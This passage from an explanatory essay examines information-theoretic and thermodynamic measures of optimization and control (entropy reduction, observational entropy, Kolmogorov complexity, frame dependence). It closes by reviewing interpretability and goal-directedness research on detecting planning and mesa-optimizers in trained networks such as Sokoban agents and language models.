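| Waste bit only | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
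| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the swap is the only action, the baseline depends on which bits an observer tracks. An observer who tracks only the switch sees it always set to 1, which can remove a full bit. One who tracks only the waste bit sees it set to a random value. One who tracks both sees the four combinations rearranged.

The same thing happens whenever a controller reads a bit and sets it to 0. Suppose its memory starts at 0. Reading copies the bit into the memory, and the controller then flips the bit if the memory holds a 1. The bit is now 0 and the memory holds the old random value, so the controller has swapped the two. Under the control bound, this counts as 1 bit of entropy reduction because the bound's Y leaves out the memory.

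Daniel C's *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* uses this accounting to classify optimizers. An optimizer can release heat into the surroundings, as Yudkowsky's person does, or store the entropy in its memory. If its memory already holds a copy of the bit, it can also clear the bit without raising entropy elsewhere. The bit and the memory together have 1 bit of entropy both before and after the bit is cleared, because a copy adds no entropy.

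Physicists had to deal with the same problem to make sense of the second law of thermodynamics. If one describes every particle of a closed system exactly, the entropy never changes, yet the second law says that it tends to rise. Šafránek, Deutsch and Aguirre (2017), in *Quantum coarse-grained entropy and thermodynamics*, resolve this with what they call observational entropy. An observer sorts the detailed states into classes that he can tell apart. If class i has probability p_i and contains V_i detailed states, the classical version of the formula is

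S = −Σ p_i log₂(p_i / V_i).

This adds the uncertainty about the class to the average uncertainty about the detailed state within it. For an observer who tracks only the switch, each class contains two combinations, so the swap lowers S from 2 bits to 1. For an observer who tracks the waste bit, the swap raises S from 1 bit to 2.

Observational entropy and the entropy of the tracked variable can differ greatly when the classes differ in size. Suppose 100 gas molecules start in the left half of a box and then spread out, and an observer counts how many are on the left. The entropy of the count rises from 0 to about 4.4 bits. Observational entropy rises from 0 to 100 bits, because each molecule could now be in either half.

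In this picture, the second law describes a drift towards larger classes, with rare, brief reversals. The swap can go the other way because someone supplied a bit in a known state.

The observer can't always choose the classes freely. According to *A brief introduction to observational entropy* (Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues, 2020), the entropy of a system in equilibrium uses classes based on conserved quantities such as total energy, so they depend mainly on the system itself. If the system is still changing, the observer has to divide it into parts. For an ice cube melting in a cup of water, it makes sense to treat the ice as one part and the water as another. Putting half the ice and half the water into each part is equally valid, but the entropy could then start near its maximum and hardly rise as the ice melts.

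Leaving out a variable can even make the control bound look false. Suppose two switches control a hallway light, which is on when their positions differ. Each switch starts up or down at random. A resident looks at the upstairs switch and sets the downstairs one to match, so the light ends up off. An observer who records only the light and the downstairs switch finds that the light has lost 1 bit of entropy. The resident's action is independent of whether the light was on before, so I(X;A) is 0. The baseline is also 0, because setting the downstairs switch without looking upstairs leaves the light random. The bound then appears to require 1 ≤ 0 + 0.

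The theorem assumes that the dynamics P(Y|X,A) are the same for every policy. Here they aren't, because the resident reacts to the upstairs switch, which the observer treats as noise. Adding the switch to the state fixes the calculation. In general, the observer needs to group states into classes so that the current class contains all the information relevant to future classes. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) assume in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* that physical systems have such classes, but they say it is an open problem when a given choice comes close.

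### Which coordinates?

Suppose a drug leaves the blood at a rate proportional to its concentration x. Then dx/dt = −kx, the same equation as for the ball in oil, except that x is always positive. Suppose also that the concentration halves every hour and that nobody knows exactly how much the patient took.

If a nurse records the concentration x in milligrams per litre, the entropy falls by 1 bit per hour, as it did for the ball. A colleague records the logarithm of the concentration, y = ln x. Then dy/dt = −k, so every possible value falls by the same amount and the entropy stays constant. A third person records how many litres of blood contain one milligram. This number doubles every hour, so its entropy rises by 1 bit per hour. Anyone can convert each record into the other two without losing information.

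The conversion rule is

h(Y) = h(X) + average of log₂|dy/dx|.

For the logarithm, dy/dx is 1/x, which doubles every hour, so the correction grows by 1 bit per hour and cancels the fall. Rounding the values doesn't remove the disagreement. An instrument accurate to 1 milligram per litre behaves like the first record, and one accurate to 1 per cent behaves like the second. The log ratio of basin to target also depends on the scale. If a process takes every position between 1 and 33 centimetres to somewhere between 1 and 2 centimetres, the ratio is 5 bits in centimetres and 2.33 bits in logarithms.

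The excess reduction is 0 in all three drug records, because no one is controlling anything and the baseline changes along with the entropy. But with a controller present, the excess also depends on the coordinate. For example, a block is on a long rail, somewhere between 100 and 132 centimetres from a wall, and a machine can push it up to 99 metres in either direction. The machine learns which one-centimetre interval the block is in and pushes it to between 100 and 101 centimetres. When position is measured in centimetres, a blind push shifts the range of possible positions without narrowing it, so the baseline is 0. The machine uses 5 bits of information and has an excess of 5 bits.

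On a logarithmic scale, the machine's entropy reduction is almost the same, at 4.8 bits. But a blind push from about 1 metre to about 100 metres shrinks the spread of possible logarithms by a factor of 100, which removes 6.6 bits. The baseline is therefore at least 6.6 bits, and the machine's excess is −1.8 bits or lower. An observer using this scale could not tell from the entropies alone that the machine looks at the block.

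Mutual information doesn't have this problem. Any relabelling that can be undone, such as taking logarithms, leaves I(X;A) unchanged, so the machine uses 5 bits with either ruler.

Recording the state or the action more coarsely can lower the measured mutual information between them but can't raise it. If a player in the guessing game copies the first digit and fills in the rest with ones, he uses 1 bit of information about the string, but an observer who records only the string's last four digits finds 0 bits. By contrast, leaving out variables can move entropy reduction in either direction, as the swap shows. So of the quantities in the control bound, the information used comes closest to being the same for every observer, although it ranks controllers badly.

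### Where does the controller end?

The amount of information a controller uses depends on where we draw its boundary. Suppose a room is equally likely to be at 18 or 22 degrees. In half an hour it warms by 2 degrees if the heater is on and cools by 2 if it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 18 and off at 22, so the room ends at 20 either way.

| What counts as the controller | Information used (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) | Blind baseline (bits) | Excess (bits) |
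|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thermostat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing, since the thermostat is part of the room | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A tenant who sets the dial to 20 without checking the temperature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the thermostat is the controller, its blind actions only shift the temperature, so the baseline is 0. If it is part of the room, the room's own dynamics bring both temperatures to 20. An engineer who designs a governor for a steam engine and a factory owner who buys the engine with the governor fitted disagree in the same way, though they would make identical predictions about the engine's speed.

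Observers can also draw the boundary inside the thermostat. Suppose its sensor is wrong one time in ten. If the sensor is part of the controller, the controller uses 0.53 bits of information about the temperature. If the sensor is part of the room and the state is its reading, the controller uses a full bit. Both boundaries appear in published work. Touchette and Lloyd treat the sensor and actuator as one device, while Ruffini (2025), comparing control theories in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, groups a thermostat's sensor with the room and the heater.

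### How probable was it?

The tidying robot scored 11 bits because its owner was almost certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy. Suppose he has a flatmate who knows that a cleaner comes every other day and always leaves the room tidy. The flatmate gives the robot 0 bits on the cleaner's days and agrees with the owner on the other days.

Better information can raise the score. A visitor who knows that a cleaner comes every other day, but not which days, thinks the room has about an even chance of being tidy without the robot, and so gives the robot 1 bit every day. The flatmate, who knows more, gives it 0 or 11 bits, which averages 5.5. As long as the visitor's probability is the average of the flatmate's, the flatmate's average score can't be lower than the visitor's, because the logarithm gives small probabilities such high scores.

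The control quantities also depend on what the observer knows. The player who copies all five digits uses and removes 5 bits only if every string is equally likely. For an observer who knows that the strings always start with 00, both quantities are 3 bits. For one who has already seen the string, both are 0.

If strings come from a real random process, such as a computer's generator, the observers can agree to use its long-run frequencies. But often there is only one case, or nobody agrees on which cases belong together.

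### Does the score describe the world?

Garrett Baker, a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objects to any measure that depends on what the observer knows. He argues that under such a measure, learning how an agent works would make its results less optimized, and a programmer's optimization algorithm would no longer count as one once he knew where it would end up. Altair replies that the ranking score measures surprise on the assumption that no optimizer is present, so it doesn't fall when someone learns about the optimizer.

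Baker answers that nothing will be an optimizer to someone who knows everything. He compares the measure to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair accepts that this would be a bad definition, but says the bits were only meant to measure how much optimization there is, as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

Another commenter finds the comparison with length unconvincing, because length is a property of the object while a default probability depends on someone's model of the world. The commenter sees the same problem in thermodynamics, arguing that if entropy were only our uncertainty, ice cubes would melt because we become less certain about their state, which can't be right.

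The robot's defender says that the 11 bits measure the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the robot, not uncertainty about the robot, and that learning more can make this difference larger or smaller. The cleaner example supports this, so Baker's conclusion is too strong for the ranking measure. But it is literally true for the control quantities. If an observer knows the starting state exactly, there is no entropy to remove and nothing to learn, so I(X;A) is 0 and the excess can't be positive.

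The defender's controlled experiment compares a messy room that has the robot with one that doesn't. The score then doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but it still isn't unique, because someone has to decide what the two rooms must have in common. If the cleaner's timetable may vary between trials, the room will be tidy without the robot about half the time, and the robot scores 1 bit. If the experimenter always picks a day without the cleaner, the robot scores 11 bits. If the experimenter could copy every atom in the building, and the laws of physics were deterministic, every trial without the robot would end the same way, and the score would be either 0 or infinite.

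Altair's reply therefore explains what the number means but doesn't determine its value. "No optimizer" has to mean a particular world without one, and two people can agree that the robot is absent while imagining different worlds.

### Description length instead of probability

One reply in that discussion suggests replacing the probabilities with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while most strings of a million random digits have no program much shorter than themselves. The reply argues that an ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about it. It also argues that a system may be objectively optimized when the complexity of its state falls. The reply's author was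 still working out the mathematics.

Daniel C makes a related case with Maxwell's demon, which can keep sorting molecules only while it has free memory. The amount of free memory it can use shouldn't depend on an onlooker's beliefs. If its memory contains the first million binary digits of π, the demon can replace them with a short program that calculates π and use the freed space, even if an onlooker who doesn't recognize the digits assigns them a million bits of entropy. Complexity correctly reflects how far the digits can be compressed, while Shannon entropy depends on the onlooker.

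The drawback is that K depends on the programming language. According to *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025), Kolmogorov noticed this when he defined complexity in 1965. His answer was that some languages are optimal, meaning that no other language shortens the description of any string by more than a constant number of bits. The constant depends on the two languages but not on the string.

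The constant hardly matters for physics. Ebtekar and Hutter consider two computers so different that a program translating between them takes 12 gibibytes, or about 10¹¹ bits, far larger than any practical interpreter they know of. Switching from one computer to the other would still change the entropy of any system by at most 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. By comparison, a 10-gram ice cube gains about 12 joules per kelvin of entropy when it melts.

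The amounts in this subject are often only 5, 11 or 50 bits, small enough for the choice of programming language to matter. One language may have a very short program for 00000 and another may have one for 10110. In that case, a player who turns 10110 into 00000 lowers the complexity in the first language and raises it in the second. Ebtekar and Hutter suspect that the laws of nature may favour certain computers, since a small physical machine can't have arbitrary data built in, but they haven't made this argument rigorous.

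Using complexity also doesn't settle which variables to measure. If one register holds a million random bits and another holds a million zeros, swapping their contents lowers the first register's complexity by about a million bits and raises the second's by as much. The complexity of both together stays the same up to a constant.

### Does the control bound survive?

The control bound has no obvious version for complexity. Let x be the starting string, a the action and y the final string. Define the shared information I(x:a) as the number of bits by which knowing a shortens the shortest description of x. The simplest translation of the bound is

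K(x) − K(y) ≤ blind baseline + I(x:a).

This is false if the baseline comes from merging states, as it does in the ordinary bound. Suppose someone builds a machine around a particular random string of a million bits. The machine outputs zeros if it holds this string and the player enters the string's first 50 bits. Otherwise it leaves its string unchanged. Each action merges at most two strings, so the baseline is 1 bit. The entry shares 50 bits with the string, so the limit would be 51 bits, but the complexity falls by about a million.

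The machine itself contains the million digits, so if the programs that describe strings can also look up the machine's rules, the special string has a very short description ("the one in the machine") and its complexity hardly falls. With this change, a version of the bound holds for deterministic rules. The argument takes three steps, where k is again the largest number of starting states that one action merges.

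1. Someone who knows the rules, a and y can list every starting state that a sends to y. There are at most k, so about log₂ k more bits are enough to pick out x.
2. The shortest description of x for someone who knows a is therefore at most log₂ k bits longer than the shortest description of y, plus a constant.
3. The shortest description of x for someone who doesn't know a is longer by I(x:a), which gives K(x) − K(y) ≤ log₂ k + I(x:a) + constant.

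The baseline is the same log₂ k as in the original theorem. The bound now applies to a single event, without probabilities, but the constant makes it useless for five-digit strings. The bound also requires everyone to treat the rules as known.

Ruffini proves a result that doesn't take the rules as known. He represents the world and its regulator as two programs and compares the complexity of the world's output with the regulator switched on and off. Let Δ be the amount by which the regulator lowers it. An observer who starts by giving each program of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ, and then sees the regulated output, gives any particular pair of programs a probability of at most

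C · 2^(M − Δ),

where M is the information the two programs share and C is a constant. Unlike I(X;A), M includes knowledge of the rules. A player's program that contains the code for the reset button shares that code with the computer, even if it never looks at the string.

Ruffini's conclusion that a large Δ means the regulator very probably shares a lot of information with the world doesn't follow, because the formula limits the probability of only one pair at a time. Someone can mute a television, replacing a soundtrack of a billion random bits with silence, without knowing anything about the soundtrack. Any particular soundtrack is extremely improbable, but there are 2^1,000,000,000 of them, and their combined probability isn't small. A large fall in complexity can therefore happen without much information, just as a large fall in entropy can with the reset button.

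No algorithm can calculate K for every string, so Ruffini suggests using ordinary compression software to get an upper limit. To get the same number, two observers then have to agree on the software and on what to record. A thermostat with a broken sensor that always reads 20 degrees would produce a record that compresses very well, whatever the actual temperature.

### A measure taken from physics

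Physics can settle the choice of coordinates for mechanical systems. If one tracks every particle's position and momentum, the volume of a set of possible states stays constant as the system evolves (Liouville's theorem). Šafránek, Aguirre and Deutsch (2019) argue in *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version* that the number of detailed states in a set shouldn't change over time either, so this volume is the right way to count them. Volume measured using positions alone, or an uneven weighting of positions and momenta, generally isn't conserved.

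If all observers count states with the same measure, their choice of coordinates doesn't affect the result. The drug record illustrates this, although the example simply assumes that equal ranges of concentration count equally. Suppose an observer sorts the concentrations into classes of equal width on the logarithmic scale. The probabilities of the classes only shift along the scale over time, so their entropy stays constant. But a class at half the concentration covers half the range, so the average of log₂ V falls by 1 bit per hour. Observational entropy therefore falls by 1 bit per hour, as it did in milligrams per litre.

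Outside mechanics, someone has to choose the measure. Physics has no natural volume for prices or chess positions, and for concentrations it is unclear whether equal absolute steps or equal percentage changes should count equally.

The measure also doesn't specify which variables to use. The entropy of all the particles in a closed system is constant, so measuring every particle always gives an entropy reduction of exactly 0. Šafránek and colleagues prove that dividing states into finer classes never raises observational entropy, so recording more detail either leaves it unchanged or moves it towards that constant value.

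Even with sensible classes, the physical entropy would mostly measure how much energy the robot wastes and reveal almost nothing about the room. If the tidying robot releases one joule of heat at room temperature, it raises the entropy of the surroundings by about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The 11 bits for the tidy room are negligible by comparison.

### Accepting a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reinforcement learning researchers Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) propose to stop looking for a measure that is the same for everyone. They argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame, which has four parts.

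- *A boundary* between the system and its surroundings. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or not.
- *A set of variables* for deciding what causes what. One reasonable choice can make something the source of its own actions while another doesn't.
- *A test for goals*. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, and a reward that is always 0 fits any behaviour at all.
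- *A rule for what counts as adapting*. A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in its policy counts.

The control bound already fixes the last part, since it counts a policy as sighted if its actions depend on the state. Two of the other parts correspond to the boundary and the variables in the earlier examples. The list doesn't include probabilities, which a measure in bits would require.

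The argument is convincing but incomplete. Abel and colleagues describe it as purely philosophical, don't define a frame mathematically, and leave open how to choose one. In physics, velocity also depends on the frame, but two observers who know their relative motion can convert their results. Some of the choices above allow this too. The formula for h(Y) converts between coordinates, and two people who disagree about the cleaner can compute each other's scores once they have compared default probabilities. But someone who recorded only Yudkowsky's switch can't work out what happened to the waste bit without a model of the whole system, and with that model he could calculate the result for every frame.

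A relative measure is still useful if people fix the frame before they look at the behaviour. If we treat the thermostat as the controller, the one with the perfect sensor has an excess reduction of 1 bit and the one whose sensor is wrong one time in ten has 0.43 bits, which is the right order. But both score 0 if we count the thermostat as part of the room. A buyer comparing thermostats has a good reason to draw the boundary around the thermostat, because that is the part he can replace.

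## Can these measures find an optimizer inside a trained AI system?

Some of the choices that divided observers of the thermostat are already settled for a trained neural network. The network is a file of numbers, called weights, so its boundary is clear, and its outputs are its actions. An experimenter can replace those outputs with random ones to get a default, so Demski's worry that you have to find the agent before building a default distribution matters less. The experimenter still has to decide what would count as an optimizer.

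A trained network might count as an optimizer if it reliably brings about good outcomes. It might also count if its behaviour carries information about its environment, so that someone can learn how the environment works by studying the network's choices. The most demanding definition requires the network to search internally, forming and comparing possible plans before it acts. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and co-authors introduced the word "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Nobody had an example at the time, according to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025).

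A network that has memorized good answers will probably fail on a new kind of problem, while one that searches may solve it, perhaps in a way nobody expected.

### A table and a search

Two different programs can play the guessing game perfectly. One looks up the right entry for each string in a table with 32 rows. The other runs its own copy of the game, tries all 32 entries and submits the one that produces 00000. Both always enter the computer's string, so both get the same scores as the player who sees all five digits.

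The two programs must get the same scores, because an observer calculates the control quantities from the starting distribution, the policy P(A|X) and the dynamics, which are all the same for both programs. The ranking score, Garrabrant's score and the loss relative to a goal depend on which outcomes follow from which states, and this is also the same for both.

Flint's notion of robustness seems more promising because it allows disturbances inside the program. If someone overwrites one row of the table, that row stays wrong, while a search that checks its answer can start again. But a program that stores three copies of the table and takes a majority vote also recovers from one overwritten row, without searching.

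An observer who sees only a system's behaviour can rule out a lookup table by showing that the table would be too big. In Sokoban, a puzzle that researchers often use to study planning, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Even without inner walls, an eight-by-eight grid allows about 24 trillion arrangements of player, boxes and targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained on 250 million moves, about one for every 100,000 arrangements. A network that solves new levels after such training can't be looking up complete answers, but it could still be using many rules of thumb, such as keeping boxes out of corners, without ever comparing two plans.

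### Inferring information from performance

Several theorems start from good performance and infer something about the system that achieves it. An early one is Conant and Ashby's Good Regulator theorem (1970). Their regulator sees the state of a system and picks an action, and the state and action together determine an output. If the regulator makes the output's entropy as low as possible and never randomizes needlessly, its action must be a fixed function of the state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this to a regulator that sees only part of the system. Randomizing between two actions can't help this regulator, because the entropy of a mixture of two output distributions is at least the average of their entropies, so one of the actions alone does at least as well. The best regulator also has no reason to react differently to two observations that imply the same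 probabilities for the system's states. Conant and Ashby concluded that a good regulator must model its system. But the essay stresses that the theorem concerns only inputs and outputs, and that in some set-ups a regulator that always takes the same action qualifies, such as the player who always presses the reset button. A commenter on the essay adds that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything.

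*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an observer can learn about an environment from an optimal policy. The environment has n states, and the agent can take m actions in each. It is defined by its transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each state after each action in each state. The agent sees the current state and always takes the same action in the same state, so its policy is a table with n rows. Each state has a fixed reward, and a policy is optimal if no other policy collects more.

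The observer knows the reward but not the environment, and at first considers all possible lists of transition probabilities equally likely. If he then learns which policy is optimal, he gains exactly

n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. For a robot that moves between 100 rooms and has four actions in each, this is 100 × 2 = 200 bits.

The proof uses a symmetry. If two policies differ only in room 7, where one presses a red button and the other a blue one, then every environment in which the first is optimal has a twin in which the second is optimal. The twin is identical except that the red and blue buttons in room 7 have exchanged effects. Exchanging two sets of probabilities doesn't change the volume of a set of environments, so the two policies are optimal in equally large shares of all environments. The same argument works for any pair of policies. Harwood and colleagues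 also show that the environments in which policies tie exactly have zero volume. The 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) therefore divide the environments into equal shares, and learning which share contains the true environment provides log₂ 4¹⁰⁰ = 200 bits.

The result holds whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed number of steps, a total reward in which later rewards count for less, or its long-run average reward. If there is only one step, every state must be a possible starting state. The reward can be anything, as long as it isn't the same in every state.

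### What do the 200 bits detect?

Unlike I(X;A), this quantity measures knowledge of the rules. In the game with the reset button, if an observer thinks all 32 entries are equally likely to be the reset, he learns 5 bits about the computer when he hears which entry is best.

The result is much less useful for detecting optimizers. A robot rewarded only in room 1 and a robot rewarded everywhere except room 1 have opposite goals, but the figure is 200 bits for both. The figure therefore can't show what a network is trying to achieve, or distinguish a harmless goal from a dangerous one.

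The 200 bits also depend on the observer already knowing that the policy is optimal. If someone filled in the robot's table by rolling dice, an observer who believed it was optimal would draw 200 bits of false conclusions from it. To check that a policy is optimal, he would normally need to know the environment, and then he would have nothing left to learn from the policy. Without that knowledge, he would need other evidence of success, such as a record of rewards far higher than other policies collect. But Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy contains.

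The figure also depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities that the observer gives to the possible environments. Harwood and colleagues show that the prior needn't be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions leaves it unchanged. In their proof the relabelling can differ from state to state, so the observer must not expect the red button to do similar things in different rooms. In most real environments he would expect it to. If he knows everything about the building except which one of 128 doors is locked, he can learn at most 7 bits from the robot's policy. For 100 states and four actions, an observer can gain at most 200 bits on average under any prior. This is a small amount compared with the environment itself, which has 39,600 independent probabilities.

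The result also doesn't show how a particular network works, as Harwood and colleagues acknowledge. A table with 100 rows and four possible entries per row takes exactly 200 bits to store. A network would meet the theorem's conditions whether it contained only this table or worked out each action by simulating the building.

An earlier theorem from the Causal Incentives Working Group reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. It applies to a policy that takes a goal as part of its input and does well on a wide range of goals. An observer can estimate all the transition probabilities by giving the policy different goals and watching what it does. Harwood and colleagues object that the required goals are unnatural. This method also shows only that the policy's choices imply these probabilities, and the network needn't store them in any recognizable form.

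### Can anyone calculate the numbers?

The blind baseline covers every starting distribution, so in a deterministic game it depends on the largest number of starting positions that one action sends to the same result. For a single move in Sokoban, that number is three. When the player moves up, he either walks into an empty square, pushes a box, or stays where he is because something is in the way, and at most one starting position of each type leads to a given final position. The baseline is therefore log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

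The observer can treat a whole game's sequence of moves as one action. There are 4⁵⁰ sequences of 50 moves, or about 10³⁰, and he would have to find the one that merges the most starting positions. For a language model that talks to people or uses the internet, nobody can even list the states.

Measuring the information a network uses doesn't require a baseline, and estimating it for a single Sokoban move is easy. A network that always makes the same move in the same position, and moves in the four directions equally often, uses 2 bits per move whether it solves every level or none.

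Estimation gets much harder when the variables have many possible values. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that take N samples and return a number that is very likely to be below the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. They prove that, with 50 samples or more, such a method will almost never return a number above

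2 ln N + 5 nats.

With a million samples, the limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. To certify 200 bits, an experimenter would need about 10²⁹ samples.

This is because samples reveal little about a distribution until values start to repeat. An experimenter who draws 1,000 samples and gets 1,000 different values can't tell whether there are 2²⁰⁰ equally likely values or only 50 million, because even with 50 million the chance of a repeat is only 1 per cent. The entropy is 200 bits in the first case and 25.6 in the second. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a method that never overestimates mutual information has to allow for the smaller figure. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published theorem that a popular estimator based on neural networks is accurate with far fewer samples.

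A similar limit, ln N nats, applies to the divergence from a known distribution to one that the experimenter can only sample, such as the loss in the goal-directed bound. A blind player at the vault has a loss of 50 bits. To certify that figure, the experimenter would have to watch about 2⁵⁰ attempts, which is as many as the player would need on average to open the door by luck.

These limits apply only to methods that must work for every distribution. McAllester and Stratos suggest an alternative without guarantees: train one model to predict the output without seeing the input and another to predict it from the input, then subtract the second model's average error, in bits, from the first's. On artificial data, this estimate was better than those from methods that maximize a lower bound. An experimenter with a simulator can also do better by choosing the starting distribution and reading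 the exact probability of each output from the network. But even an exact value of I(X;A) would be the same for a lookup table and a search that produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

### Scores for goal-directedness

Researchers who want to test AI systems have mostly used other scores. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, base their score on how well a utility function predicts a system's decisions. For a series of decisions, they construct the most random policy that achieves each level of expected utility, from the worst possible to the best, and keep the policy that predicts the system best.

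The score is at most the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the number of options at each decision. A system that makes 100 decisions with four options each, and always takes the only best one, scores the maximum of 200 bits. This matches the figure for the robot in 100 rooms, because in both cases only one of four options is optimal at each of 100 decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent tries to reach a corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. They started with agents that usually took the best action and replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of their moves with random ones. The score fell towards 0 as the share of random moves grew. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. This lowered the optimal agent's score, because more policies do well on an easy task and success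 is therefore weaker evidence of a goal.

They also ran a version in which an algorithm searches for the utility that gives the highest score, instead of being given one. This score stayed high when the goal grew to cover more squares. The agent went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching those squares better than the full goal, for which it was optimal.

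Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The CliffWorld result supports their conclusion, since the same agent's score depends on which goal the observer has in mind.

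Another of their objections is weaker. MacDermott and colleagues give any system a score of 0 for a goal it can't affect. If there is no cheese in a maze, for example, every path is equally good, and a mouse that wanders at random can't be told apart from one that is looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score that measures evidence should be 0 when there is no evidence.

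For language models, the main difficulty is choosing what the goal is about. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly what it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. The goal has to concern something the text affects, and computing the score then requires running different policies in the environment the text affects, which may be impractical outside small examples. The score also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment.

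*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means performance no better than chance. The tasks involve blocks, such as building a tower of a given height. That requires measuring the blocks accurately, so the researchers have to know how well the model can measure. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow. Under the ranking measure, the same model would get fewer bits than a more capable one that made little use of its capabilities.

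The result depends on how well the testers know the model's abilities, and a score above 1 means they misjudged those abilities. Like the other behavioural scores, it would be the same for a model that worked out its moves and one that had memorized them.

### Looking for plans inside networks

A system's behaviour can also be misleading when its picture of the world is wrong. An agent that has misjudged where the goal is may walk away from it while making moves that are sensible given what it believes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid worlds. The study trained probes, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), and used them to map the grid as the model represented it. It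 then checked whether the model's moves were good ones on that map as well as on the real grid.

The most detailed evidence of planning comes from networks that play Sokoban. They use a 2019 design that runs three rounds of computation before each move. They learned by trial and error and have no built-in model of the game, but they behave as if they plan. Taufeeque and colleagues report that showing such a network its first view of a level ten times, which gives it extra time to compute, improves the share of levels it solves by 4.7 per cent.

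Bush and colleagues call this planning only if the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, whether the network would push a box off that square later in the game, and in which direction. Other probes predicted from which side the player would next step onto the square. The probe for one square received only the 32 activations at the corresponding position and had 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have worked out a plan on its own. The probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others, and they did far better than similar probes given only the board.

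Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found cases in which the network started on an obvious route, dropped it because it was blocked, and formed a longer one. By changing the activations that represented a plan, they could also make the network carry out a different one.

Taufeeque and colleagues went further and worked out much of the algorithm. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They found that 59 of these store planned paths. For example, a high value for a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will move right. To test this, they erased what a group of channels remembered from earlier moves.

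| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The network builds its plans by marking squares next to boxes and targets, then extending paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets simultaneously. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If there are two competing paths for the same box, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains. The same features appeared in four other networks that the team trained from different random starting weights.

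The team used this knowledge to make the network solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. Longer paths were unstable until the team multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. A table of answers for small boards couldn't be adapted in this way.

These experiments also show why information alone is a poor guide to what a network does. A probe succeeds if the activations contain information about later moves, whether or not the network uses it. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the player's next move by altering activations. They succeeded in 53.2 per cent of cases using the channels they had identified, and in 20.7 per cent using earlier probes. The probes had given weight to channels that correlated with the plan but, like the dashboard camera's recordings, carried information that had little effect on the outcome. Neither Sokoban team's method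 requires calculating entropy reduction or I(X;A).

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network proves that mesa-optimizers exist. Whether it does depends on how much of an objective a search needs. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for each move, so it should prefer short routes. But its path channels don't record path length. Short paths usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the team could exploit this to make the network take the longer of two routes. They treat the strength of a path as a kind of learned value, and the way blocked paths disappear supports this view. Someone who thinks that an optimizer must score complete plans against a stored goal could reply that the network only picks the path that connects first, which is usually the right one.

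Evidence for language models is more mixed. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude planned ahead when writing rhyming poetry. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) applies a stricter test, with criteria based on causes inside the network. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, completed the same rhyming task by improvising, with no sign of a plan in its activations. Scoring only the rhymes would not have revealed this difference. The paper also reports planning in Gemma on other tasks, even in the version that had not been trained to follow instructions. That training seemed to refine the model's planning rather than create it.
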